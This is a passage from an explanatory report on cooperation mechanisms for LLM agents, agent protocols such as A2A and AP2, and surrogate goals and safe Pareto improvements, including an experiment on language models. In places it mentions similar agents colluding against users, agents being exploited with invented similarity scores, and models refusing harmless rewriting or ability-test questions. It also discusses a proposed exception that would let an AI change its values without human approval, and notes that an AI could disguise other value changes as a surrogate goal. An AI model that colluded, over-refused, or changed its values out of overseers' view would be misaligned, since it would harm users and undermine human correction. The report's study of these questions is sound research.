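| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracting had the highest mean, but most of its lead came from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracting, mediation and repetition were close together. Repetition was much less effective in the three-player game, because punishing one free-rider also hurts the player who contributed. Reputation did not help in the Traveler's Dilemma, where both variants scored slightly below the game with no mechanism.

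The means also don't show how the points were distributed. Contracts can move points from one agent to another, and under contracting Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 on the same scale, more than it would get from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. That figure varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. Still, a platform operator who looked only at total welfare would miss that one customer's agent was losing points to the others.

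The last column shows what happens if users switch to whichever models earn most. The calculation starts with equal shares of all six models and gradually increases the share of those that earn more, without any model learning. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappears, and so does the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the models that fail to cooperate lose share, and cooperation becomes almost complete. Competition between models would strengthen cooperation with these mechanisms, which is good news for platforms. The column has no figure for reputation, because partners change every round and the payoffs cannot be broken down by pairs of models.

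### Why reputation did badly

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator reduces the problem to whether to delegate. But an agent has to interpret a reputation record, and also guess how others will interpret its own.

The details fit this explanation fairly well. Under reputation, 58 per cent of the models' written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions, far more than under any other mechanism. Models punished defection, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they did not reward cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Results improved when the models were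 shown fewer past rounds.

When Tewolde and colleagues lowered the probability of another round, cooperation under reputation increased. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a good reputation should be worth less when fewer rounds are expected. The cooperation under reputation therefore probably had little to do with the argument in the proof. Cooperation under repetition was insensitive to the same change, as the theory predicts, since all the probabilities they tried (0.7 to 0.9) were above the threshold.

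Tewolde cautions that the experiment compares particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanisms. The vote probably helped mediation and contracting, because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, but in the trust game most models' contracts did so only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. The reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on a shared norm such as "standing". A platform that simply displayed "good" or "bad" might get better results.

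The software running the games also handled enforcement, observing every action correctly and transferring every payment. Contracting and mediation depend on this much more than repetition does, since an agent can stop dealing with a bad partner without anyone's help. The ranking could therefore change on a real platform, even if small games are otherwise a good guide to real trades.

### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

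AI agents may have another reason to cooperate, one that people rarely have, because two agents may run on the same model or on models that behave alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 point and hands the other agent 3. Suppose agent A treats its own switch from defecting to cooperating as a sign that agent B will make the same switch with probability *b*. A then expects to gain 3*b* points for the 1 it gives up, so cooperation looks worthwhile if *b* is above 1/3.

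Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it, while causal decision theorists reject it because A's choice does not cause B's.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into an equilibrium concept. When a player considers a new strategy, it assumes that each other player will make the same change with a given probability. At a probability of 0, the concept is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At 1, the players are exact copies and choose the best outcome they can reach by all acting alike. At probabilities in between, an equilibrium does not always exist.

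They then told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100, with most of the change between 60 and 80 per cent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. With three players instead of two, similarity did much less to increase cooperation.

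Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of several tests, ranging from questions about decision theory to coin tosses. A match between two series of coin tosses contains no information about how an agent will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised this, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when a score based on coin tosses was 100. Anyone who can invent a score could use it to exploit such agents.

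Real similarity scores gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often models agreed on moral questions or personality tests and told the models the figure, the models achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from a very hard knowledge test, on which the models' answers differed, they achieved almost none. The researchers rank the 72 per cent result second among the mechanisms, just above mediation, but call the comparison rough. It compares similarity's result in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone with the other mechanisms' averages over four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition scored 0.77, mediation 0.83 and contracting 0.84, so similarity would come fourth. The researchers also warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties.

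A platform designer who wanted to use these mechanisms would have to search through appendices to find out what each one requires. Tewolde suggests a "mechanism card", modelled on the model cards that AI companies publish with their systems. The card, which is still only a proposal, would list the infrastructure a mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the version researchers tested, its performance and any safety failures they observed. A card for contracting, for example, would have to note that the platform must observe actions and transfer payments, and that some agents may lose from the contracts they accept.

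### What the agent protocols contain

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, connects agents to each other. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, governs purchases that agents make for people. By March 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to *AgentRFC* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, says more than 150 organisations support the protocol.

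Identity is the best-developed part. An agent that uses A2A publishes an "Agent Card", a file that describes its skills and gives the address where others should send work. Somebody who tampered with the card could redirect that work, so version 1.0 of the protocol specifies how to sign cards. The owner converts the card to a standard form and adds a cryptographic signature, and a reader who checks the signature will notice any later change. The Agentic AI Foundation traces the method to existing internet standards for signing data. MCP added OAuth, a standard login system, in March 2025.

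A signature shows who issued a card and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the agent keeps its promises. Signing is also optional. *InterSAGE* (2026) notes that A2A does not yet standardise identities for the agents themselves or trust between different organisations' systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that neither A2A nor MCP includes attestation, meaning technical proof of what an agent is. It also describes a gap between the two protocols. If one agent hires another through A2A, and the second uses a tool through MCP, somebody must build the link that carries the first agent's limits over to the tool.

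Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that MCP has no reputation mechanism. ERC-8004, a standard on the Ethereum blockchain, does support reputation, with public registers for agents' identities and for feedback about them. It has been used enough for an empirical study, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

A2A has no enforceable contracts either. It tracks a task from "submitted" through "working" to "completed" or "failed", but Tomašev and colleagues observe in their February 2026 review that the other side can accept a "completed" task without checking it. They also found no structured way for two agents to agree on scope, cost and liability before work begins. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a later work, describes a similar gap. It uses A2A to carry negotiation and conflict resolution between agents,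 but notes that the specification defines neither.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which merged into A2A in August 2025, came closer. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes its set message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering an offer. These messages would not be enough on their own, because without enforcement an agent can accept an offer and then defect. Game theorists would count such an unenforced exchange as non-binding talk.

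AP2 comes closest to a commitment. When an agent buys something, a signed Checkout Mandate records the purchase, and a Payment Mandate proves that the user authorised the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes the next steps. The shopping agent passes the Payment Mandate to the provider that holds the user's payment details, which verifies it and issues a payment token limited to this purchase. The merchant's payment processor checks the limits and settles the payment, and both sides of the sale return receipts. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* presents the mandates as evidence for later disputes.

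A mandate restricts what an agent can spend, and others can verify the restriction. It mainly protects the user from the agent and the merchant from a customer who denies having ordered. It does not make one agent's payment depend on whether the other did good work. Tomašev and colleagues found that AP2 had no way to release payments in stages, claw them back, or hold them in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the buyer receives what was agreed. Version 0.2 of AP2 appeared two months later. According to the FIDO Alliance, its main addition lets agents buy things while the user is absent, following instructions given in advance.

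### Where these devices came from

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* states that the aim is secure payments that do not depend on one company's platform. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that the alliance set up two groups, one for authentication and one for payments, because existing login systems assume a person is present. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says fraud systems, dispute procedures and regulators need information on what the user authorised and whether the agent stayed within those limits.

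These are the concerns of banks, merchants and security engineers, and they are enough to explain the design. The FCC's 1994 order named the economists whose work it used. The agent protocols appear to have no comparable record, so their design more likely came from ordinary commerce and security practice. Researchers in cooperative AI may have had some informal influence, especially inside Google, but the fact that an identity system is also useful for reputation isn't enough to show that they did.

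### Proposals for what is missing

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) connects the theory to these systems most clearly. It uses the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems outside the agents that shape how agents interact, and compares these systems to traffic lights and roundabouts rather than driving lessons. Some of the paper's proposals would link an agent to a legally responsible person or company, certify its properties, or give each running copy its own identifier. Others would isolate agents' internet traffic, report incidents or reverse an agent's actions.

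Their section on commitment devices draws directly on research into why rational parties fail to reach agreements, including later work by Clifton and colleagues. They list devices such as escrow, legal contracts and assurance contracts, under which people pay into a project only if enough others do, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The easiest device for software agents to use is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Agent A can write one that pays B under certain conditions, and B can read it before starting work.

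Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of commitment devices. A smart contract that depends on whether a builder has painted a wall needs a reliable source to report it. A user may be able to escape a commitment by switching the agent off. Agents that cooperate better with each other may do so at the expense of people outside the agreement. Chan and colleagues expect companies to have a commercial reason to build commitment devices, but think the devices will be most useful once agents can negotiate complex deals. They suggest that work on infrastructure for more distant abilities could wait.

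In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) look at the whole market instead of single deals. They expect AI agents to form their own economy, and ask how separate it should be from the human one. Automated traders probably caused the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and a similar failure among agents would do less damage if the two economies were separated. One way to separate them is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money.

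They also propose auctions based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's work. Every user's agent would receive the same amount of this currency and bid for scarce resources such as computing time. The result should pass an "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and remaining currency to their own. They concede that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent could bid more cleverly.

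For reputation, the paper suggests digital certificates. A marketplace could sign a statement that a seller completed a sale, the seller would keep the statement, and a later buyer could verify the signature. The certificates would be tied to a lasting identifier that works across platforms. For some benefits, a person would also have to prove that they are a single human being, so that nobody could claim extra shares for invented users.

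This design makes a good record hard to forge, but it is less suited to recording bad behaviour. A seller that keeps its own certificates has no reason to show the ones that count against it, but the theory of reputation depends on partners finding out about defections. The marketplace would have to publish complaints itself or revoke earlier certificates. The paper's design already lets regulators revoke certificates, so this problem could be fixed.

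*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which shares several authors with *Virtual Agent Economies*, proposes additions to the protocols based on these ideas. A task in A2A could specify in advance what evidence of completion the buyer requires and whether that evidence releases money from escrow. Agents could respond to a request for work with signed bids, each backed by a small deposit. A buyer who disputed the result would have to put up a matching deposit, and a panel of people or AI agents would decide who loses their deposit. This would encourage agents to do good work and discourage buyers from making false complaints.

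Everyone who wrote that paper works at Google DeepMind, and Google created both A2A and AP2. Few proposals in this field come from a company so well placed to adopt them. But the authors call the additions "merely illustrative examples", and a research paper from a company's lab does not commit the teams that maintain its products. The paper is better evidence that Google could adopt the additions than that it has.

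### How far each device has come

On the five-stage scale, the game-theoretic mechanisms have generally reached tests on current models, while the devices that companies have adopted come from elsewhere:

| Device | Furthest stage for AI agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition, mediation, contracting | Test on current models | Tewolde and colleagues |
| Similarity signals | Test on current models | Kundu and colleagues |
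| Reputation | Deployed system | ERC-8004; no known link to the experiments |
| Login for tools | Deployed system | MCP; ordinary security practice |
| Signed Agent Cards | Adopter's document, with optional use | A2A 1.0; ordinary security practice |
| Payment mandates | Adopter's document | AP2; fraud and dispute rules |
| Escrow and deposits in A2A | Proposal without a reported prototype | Tomašev and colleagues |
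| Mechanism cards | Proposal | Tewolde |

Which devices are adopted first depends partly on whether they benefit someone who adopts them alone. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use some infrastructure, such as a tool for reversing an agent's mistakes, even if nobody else does. A communication protocol is useless until others use it too. A contract needs both a willing partner and someone to enforce it, which makes it harder to adopt on the open internet.

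A single marketplace has an easier task because it can make accepting its rules a condition of entry. A2A now lets developers add their own requirements and task states through extensions. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* counts four official example extensions, for purposes such as timestamps and tracing, and none of them for governance. A marketplace operator could use an extension to require a deposit or a contract from every agent on its platform, without waiting for the rest of the industry to agree.

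## Surrogate goals: from a bargaining idea to a prototype in language models

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a firm gives its own agent to attract threats. Anyone who wants to pressure the firm can threaten this goal, which the firm itself does not care about. Unlike a contract, a surrogate goal does not require the other side's consent. The idea dates from 2016. Researchers have since named it, developed a formal theory of it and, in April 2026, run a first experiment on language models.

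### Threats against something harmless

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk but did not publish it, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2017) named the idea and gave the example of a person who fears for their life and starts to care very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would otherwise have threatened to kill them can now threaten to make the sphere. The victim may still hand over money, but if they refuse, the worst outcome is that the sphere gets made. People can hardly change what they care about in this way, but a developer could build such a goal into an AI system from the start.

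*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

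The numbers in the following calculation are invented, except for the $100. The market is worth $400 to Bob if he stays and $400 to Alice if he leaves. The advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales. His agent gives in to 40 per cent of threats, and Alice carries out every threat that fails.

| Expected value per threat | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
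| Alice's gain | 0.4 × 400 − 0.6 × 100 = $100 | $100 |
| Bob's loss from leaving the market | 0.4 × 400 = $160 | $160 |
| Bob's loss from threats carried out | 0.6 × 1,000 = $600 | $0 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob $600 on average and costs Alice nothing. It does not protect him from extortion, since he still loses $160.

Bob's agent has to react to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to only 37 per cent of the threats to burn money, Alice's expected gain from them would fall to 0.37 × 400 − 0.63 × 100 = $85, and she would go back to threatening advertisements. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one remedy, making the harmless threat somewhat cheaper for the threatener. In this example, Alice would be as well off as before if she had to stake about $76 instead of $100. Oesterheld and colleagues mention another, making the agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats. This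 could backfire if Alice does not notice the surrogate goal and threatens advertisements anyway.

Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. If threats became more profitable, Bob would face more of them. If they became less profitable, Alice might punish Bob for adopting the goal by harming things he really cares about. The goal should also not interfere with Bob's other goals when nobody is making threats. Caring about platinum spheres of a precise size would rarely interfere, because they hardly ever occur. Burning money is more common, and an agent that hated it might waste Bob's resources on preventing it elsewhere.

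### A guarantee that needs no forecast

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021; full journal version 2022) developed the idea into a general theory. In its setting, people or firms leave a game to representatives whose judgement they trust, such as AI agents, without knowing how the representatives will play. If the game has several equilibria, the people or firms may not even be able to put probabilities on the outcomes. They can, however, change the representatives' instructions by ruling out some moves or by telling them to value outcomes differently.

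Call the original game Γ and the game under the new instructions Γˢ. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives reach when they play Γ, and uᵢ the true payoff to the person or firm *i*. Then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every *i*, with certainty.

The SPI is strict if at least one party also has some chance of doing better. An ordinary bargain only has to be better on average, and the parties may disagree about the average. In Chicken, for example, if each driver is sure that the other will swerve, both will reject a coin toss to decide who swerves. An SPI avoids this disagreement because it is at least as good for both drivers whichever one is right.

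Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example has two countries that both want a desert with oil. Each can claim it or yield, with or without an army. Having an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so their representatives would normally bring one, and two claims would mean war. The countries could instead agree to tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat two unarmed claims as if they were as bad as a war. The representatives then face the same dilemma as before. If they would have gone to war, they now make two unarmed claims instead, without any deaths.

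The certainty depends on assuming that representatives never choose a move when another is better whatever the others do, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. These assumptions are mild, but finding an SPI under them can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. If the parties can also create new options by combining existing outcomes, the problem becomes computationally easy.

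Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. Their example is a version of Chicken in which player B can also concede (A's payoff first):

| | B dares | B swerves | B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

B never concedes, because swerving always pays B more. But conceding produces the largest total, 8 points, and the players can use it. They first play a "token" game in which each announces "dare" or "swerve". The announcements have no effect of their own, but the players have committed in advance to turn each pair of announcements into real moves and payments:

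| Announcements (A, B) | What the players then do | Payoffs | Payoffs in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, swerve | B concedes, A pays B 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve, dare | B concedes, A pays B 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | B concedes, A pays B 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare, dare | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

The last row follows from 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2. Every original payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, which is at least as high as *v* when *v* is at most 5. The payoffs have only changed scale, so daring is exactly as tempting as before. The players should therefore announce what they would have done, and neither can end up worse off. They can still crash, but less often.

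Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players destroy some of their own payoff or trade with an outsider who bets on the result of the token game. With an outsider, SPIs exist in almost every game in which the players' payoffs do not always add up to the same total. In randomly generated games, the new methods, particularly payments, produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods did. This result suggests that SPIs are less rare than the first theory implied, although random games are a weak guide to real negotiations.

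*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider who decides which game others will play. The operator of an agent marketplace, for example, could prefer one set of rules to another without predicting which equilibrium its users' agents will reach.

### Why an agent might refuse an improvement

An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off if they all take part, but each party has to want to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked when each party would want to. They assume that the agents are programs that can read each other's code, and that each agent maximises its own expected payoff given its beliefs about the other.

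In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for their users' meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both users get 0. If each assistant expects the other to yield, the first insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, so the users don't meet.

A "renegotiation program" could prevent this. It contains the strategy the assistant would have used anyway. If both assistants have such a program and their strategies lead to a bad outcome, each program proposes something better for both, such as slot 3. If the proposals match, the assistants carry them out; otherwise, the original result stands.

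The danger is that the other side may bargain harder once it knows failure has become less harmful. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In their model, each agent is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, so it never expects to lose by using a renegotiation program.

The agents might still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer had called this the SPI selection problem. The 2024 paper solves part of it by letting each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes that can depend on the other program. If we also assume that others will not punish an agent for enlarging its set in a particular way, each agent can secure at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making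 the other worse off. In the meeting example, slots 1 and 2 are efficient, and the worst payoff either user gets from them is 1, so each user can secure at least 1 instead of 0.

The intuition is that an agent can safely offer a fallback that leaves its opponent no better off than if the opponent had given in completely, because the opponent then has no reason to hold out for it. The guarantee does not extend beyond this minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that agents with certain beliefs will fail to improve on it, even if both could do better.

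*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) acknowledges a flaw in the construction. The program offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's behaviour appears to fix this, but the Center has not yet confirmed this formally. The main argument that self-interested agents would adopt SPIs without first agreeing on one depends on this construction, though the rest of the theory doesn't.

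### The first experiment on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals when they published theirs in April 2026. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they corrected and filtered by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy a listing in its business directory. ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 to bake pineapple pizzas. The model had to decide whether the target should give in, and the researchers collected 20 answers for each case.

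Getting behaviour worth copying took some work. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. To fix this, the researchers wrote a long prompt telling the models to ignore threats that could not hurt the user and to give in to very effective ones. Some models also took "burning money" to mean wasting it, until the prompt ruled this out.

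The researchers then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

1. Simple prompting: the prompt explained what a surrogate goal is and asked the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning: the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on example answers, so that it would respond to threats to burn money as it did to ordinary threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
3. Three steps: a first prompt asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second prompt asked the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third prompt, in a fresh conversation, asked for a response to the rewritten version.
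4. Three steps with fine-tuned translation: the same procedure, with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained on 71 scenarios to do the rewriting.

In the last step of the three-step design, the model's input contains neither the original threat nor any mention of surrogate goals. If the first two steps have worked, the model cannot treat the harmless threat less seriously, because nothing in its input indicates that the threat is harmless.

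The main measure was the squared difference between the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat with the new goal and the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat without it. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points, the same gap that led Alice to return to her advertisements in the example above. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and simple prompting did much worse. Training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

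To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In some of them, a bush fire was "threatening" a house with cash inside. Ideally, the surrogate goal would not change a model's choices in these scenarios.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change where there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
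| Simple prompt, answer only | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Simple prompt with step-by-step reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats and scores on standard ability tests almost unchanged. Fine-tuning did well on both too. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on some ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while the similarly capable GPT-4 showed no such drop. Side effects matter because an agent that reacts correctly to threats but opposes all burning of money would be a poor representative. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step method is the best overall, and the table supports this.

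Refusals weaken some of the results. GPT-3.5 often declined to rewrite threats, presumably because the task looked like a request to write one, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers also checked whether surrogate goals changed the models' stated views. Of 2,200 statements, 100 on each of 22 themes, only 197 received usable answers from every combination of model and method. None of the 197 concerned the desire for wealth, and only one concerned utilitarianism. The views that the researchers could compare hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that a surrogate goal leaves a model's other values unchanged.

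The models were also old. The researchers fine-tuned a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and published the results two years later. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are several generations behind the models in the *CoopEval* experiments. The study is therefore a prototype on the five-stage scale, not yet a test on current models. Newer models may well follow the three steps more reliably, but they might also refuse different requests, so researchers would need to repeat the test.

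A larger gap is that the scenarios fixed each threat in advance, so no opposing agent chose between harming the target and burning money. The study shows that a model can be made to respond correctly, but Bob benefits only if Alice changes her threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat. They also point out that real targets have more than two options. Bob could answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

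### Whether the threatener would play along

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent really minds. Baumann noted that once an agent has a surrogate goal, it would rather keep the goal secret, because publicity invites threats against that goal. So the goal is easier to announce before the agent adopts it. If Alice thinks the announcement is a trick, she will threaten Bob's real interests as before, and he will be no worse off than without the surrogate goal.

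Software might make such announcements easier to believe, for example if Alice could run a copy of Bob's agent and watch how it responds. The three-step method may have an advantage here because its instructions are short and readable, while the effects of fine-tuning are hard to read from the model's parameters. But Alice would still need proof that the agent she inspected is the one she is dealing with. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study a less demanding case, in which others can check only afterwards whether a player kept its commitment. Such checks could be enough for firms that risk their reputation or are bound by a contract.

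Even when the announcement is honest, neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the different threats are to the other, as *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) points out. Alice may own an advertising agency and pay only $40 for a campaign that would cost others $100. She would then prefer running advertisements to burning $100, but Bob may have no way of knowing this. A further complication arises if the advertisements would also hurt Bob's suppliers, because they would then put pressure on several firms at once. Burning money would do that only if the suppliers' agents had a matching surrogate goal.

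### Open problems in the theory

Oesterheld has himself described what he calls a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI is better than some default way of bargaining, but it isn't necessarily better than the other alternatives. Suppose Bob's agent could credibly refuse every threat. Alice would then lose $100 by threatening and gain nothing, so she would leave Bob alone. He would lose nothing, compared with $160 under the surrogate goal. So Bob has no reason to prefer the surrogate goal to refusing just because it improves on his default.

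There are good practical arguments against such a policy. It makes Alice worse off, so she may try to punish it or commit first, and the two sides may end up in the conflict they wanted to avoid. But these arguments depend on the circumstances, and an SPI was appealing because it didn't require judging them. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to address this problem with improvements that work for any strategy an agent might start from, but their result depends on assumptions about punishment.

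Another problem resembles the effect of insurance, which can make people less careful. If both sides know that failed negotiations will do little damage, they may demand more from the outset. The SPI then no longer improves on what they would have done without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this:

- Participation independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not joined the SPI.
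- Foreknowledge independence: an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it demands 60 per cent of some resource whether or not the other side joins, but it chose 60 because it expected the other side to join. It would have demanded only 50 if it had known the other side would stay out. If the other side does stay out, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely, so the SPI has backfired.

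The Center does not yet know whether agents need to satisfy the second condition, and the answer affects when developers should adopt surrogate goals. A developer that sets its agent's demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will come later, has little to fear from threats and may demand too much. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about the threats, so it has a reason to be careful in what it demands. Avoiding excessive demands would therefore mean adopting surrogate goals before making any other decisions about bargaining, which is a demanding requirement for a technique that exists only as a prototype.

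### The Center's plan to reach AI companies

The Center on Long-Term Risk published its agenda for SPIs, written by DiGiovanni, in April 2026. The Center's main worry is "lock-out", where people or early AI systems may make decisions that prevent later systems from using SPIs. For instance, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource and find out too late that the other has done the same.

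A sensible safety rule could have a similar effect. The Center imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from drifting from what they intended. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, and expects it to add very little risk.

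Developers may not find this persuasive. The scenario is remote, and the exception would apply only when nobody could check whether the AI was using it honestly. An AI that wanted different values for other reasons could present them as a surrogate goal. A developer could avoid the problem by adding an approved surrogate goal before deployment, or by using something like the three-step method, which changes how the agent handles threats but leaves the model's own values unchanged. Still, the example shows that a rule written for one purpose can rule out options its writers had never heard of.

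The agenda has three parts, starting with evaluations of current models. The Center wants to find cases in which models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer options, misunderstand what an SPI is, or are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. It plans to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents. Researchers would also test whether models do better when given good explanations of SPIs. The Center intends to share the results with safety teams at AI companies, but warns that a badly designed fix could do harm, for example by making models delay commitments that would have helped.

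The second part combines more theory with a "pitch" to the technical staff who decide how companies train and deploy models. It would explain SPIs to people who may know no game theory, give historical precedents such as single combat in place of battle, and show mistakes that leading models make. At this stage, the Center asks only that companies keep the option of using SPIs open where doing so takes little effort. Its suggestions include a checklist of risk factors and good material about SPIs in training data. Companies are more likely to agree to these requests than to give a commercial product an artificial fear of burning money.

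The third part prepares for AI systems to do much of the research themselves. The Center is building a benchmark of tasks such as finding errors in arguments about SPIs and proving results in formal models. For now, it plans to use the benchmark internally and not offer it to companies for training, because better general reasoning could also have dangerous uses. In April 2026 its researchers found that models were mostly poor at conceptual work on SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. Such findings go out of date quickly, and the benchmark should help researchers notice when this one does.

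If AI systems will soon be able to do this research, they might also discover SPIs on their own. The Center accepts that advanced systems will probably use SPIs by default, but considers this too uncertain given how much damage a conflict between powerful systems could do. An early commitment might rule out SPIs before more capable systems can influence the decision, and systems that are skilled at other tasks may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. When a reader of the agenda on the forum LessWrong asked for a clearer argument that the work would matter, DiGiovanni repeated this argument and conceded that it was unlikely to be very compelling on its own.

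The reply supports early work on lock-out better than early work on the details of the theory. A binding commitment can remain in force after whoever made it learns more, so there is a case for warning developers early. There is less reason for people to settle the finer points of foreknowledge independence now if later systems could do so before committing to anything. The Center answers that an unresolved question could affect which early decisions are safe, as with surrogate goals that work only if they are adopted first.

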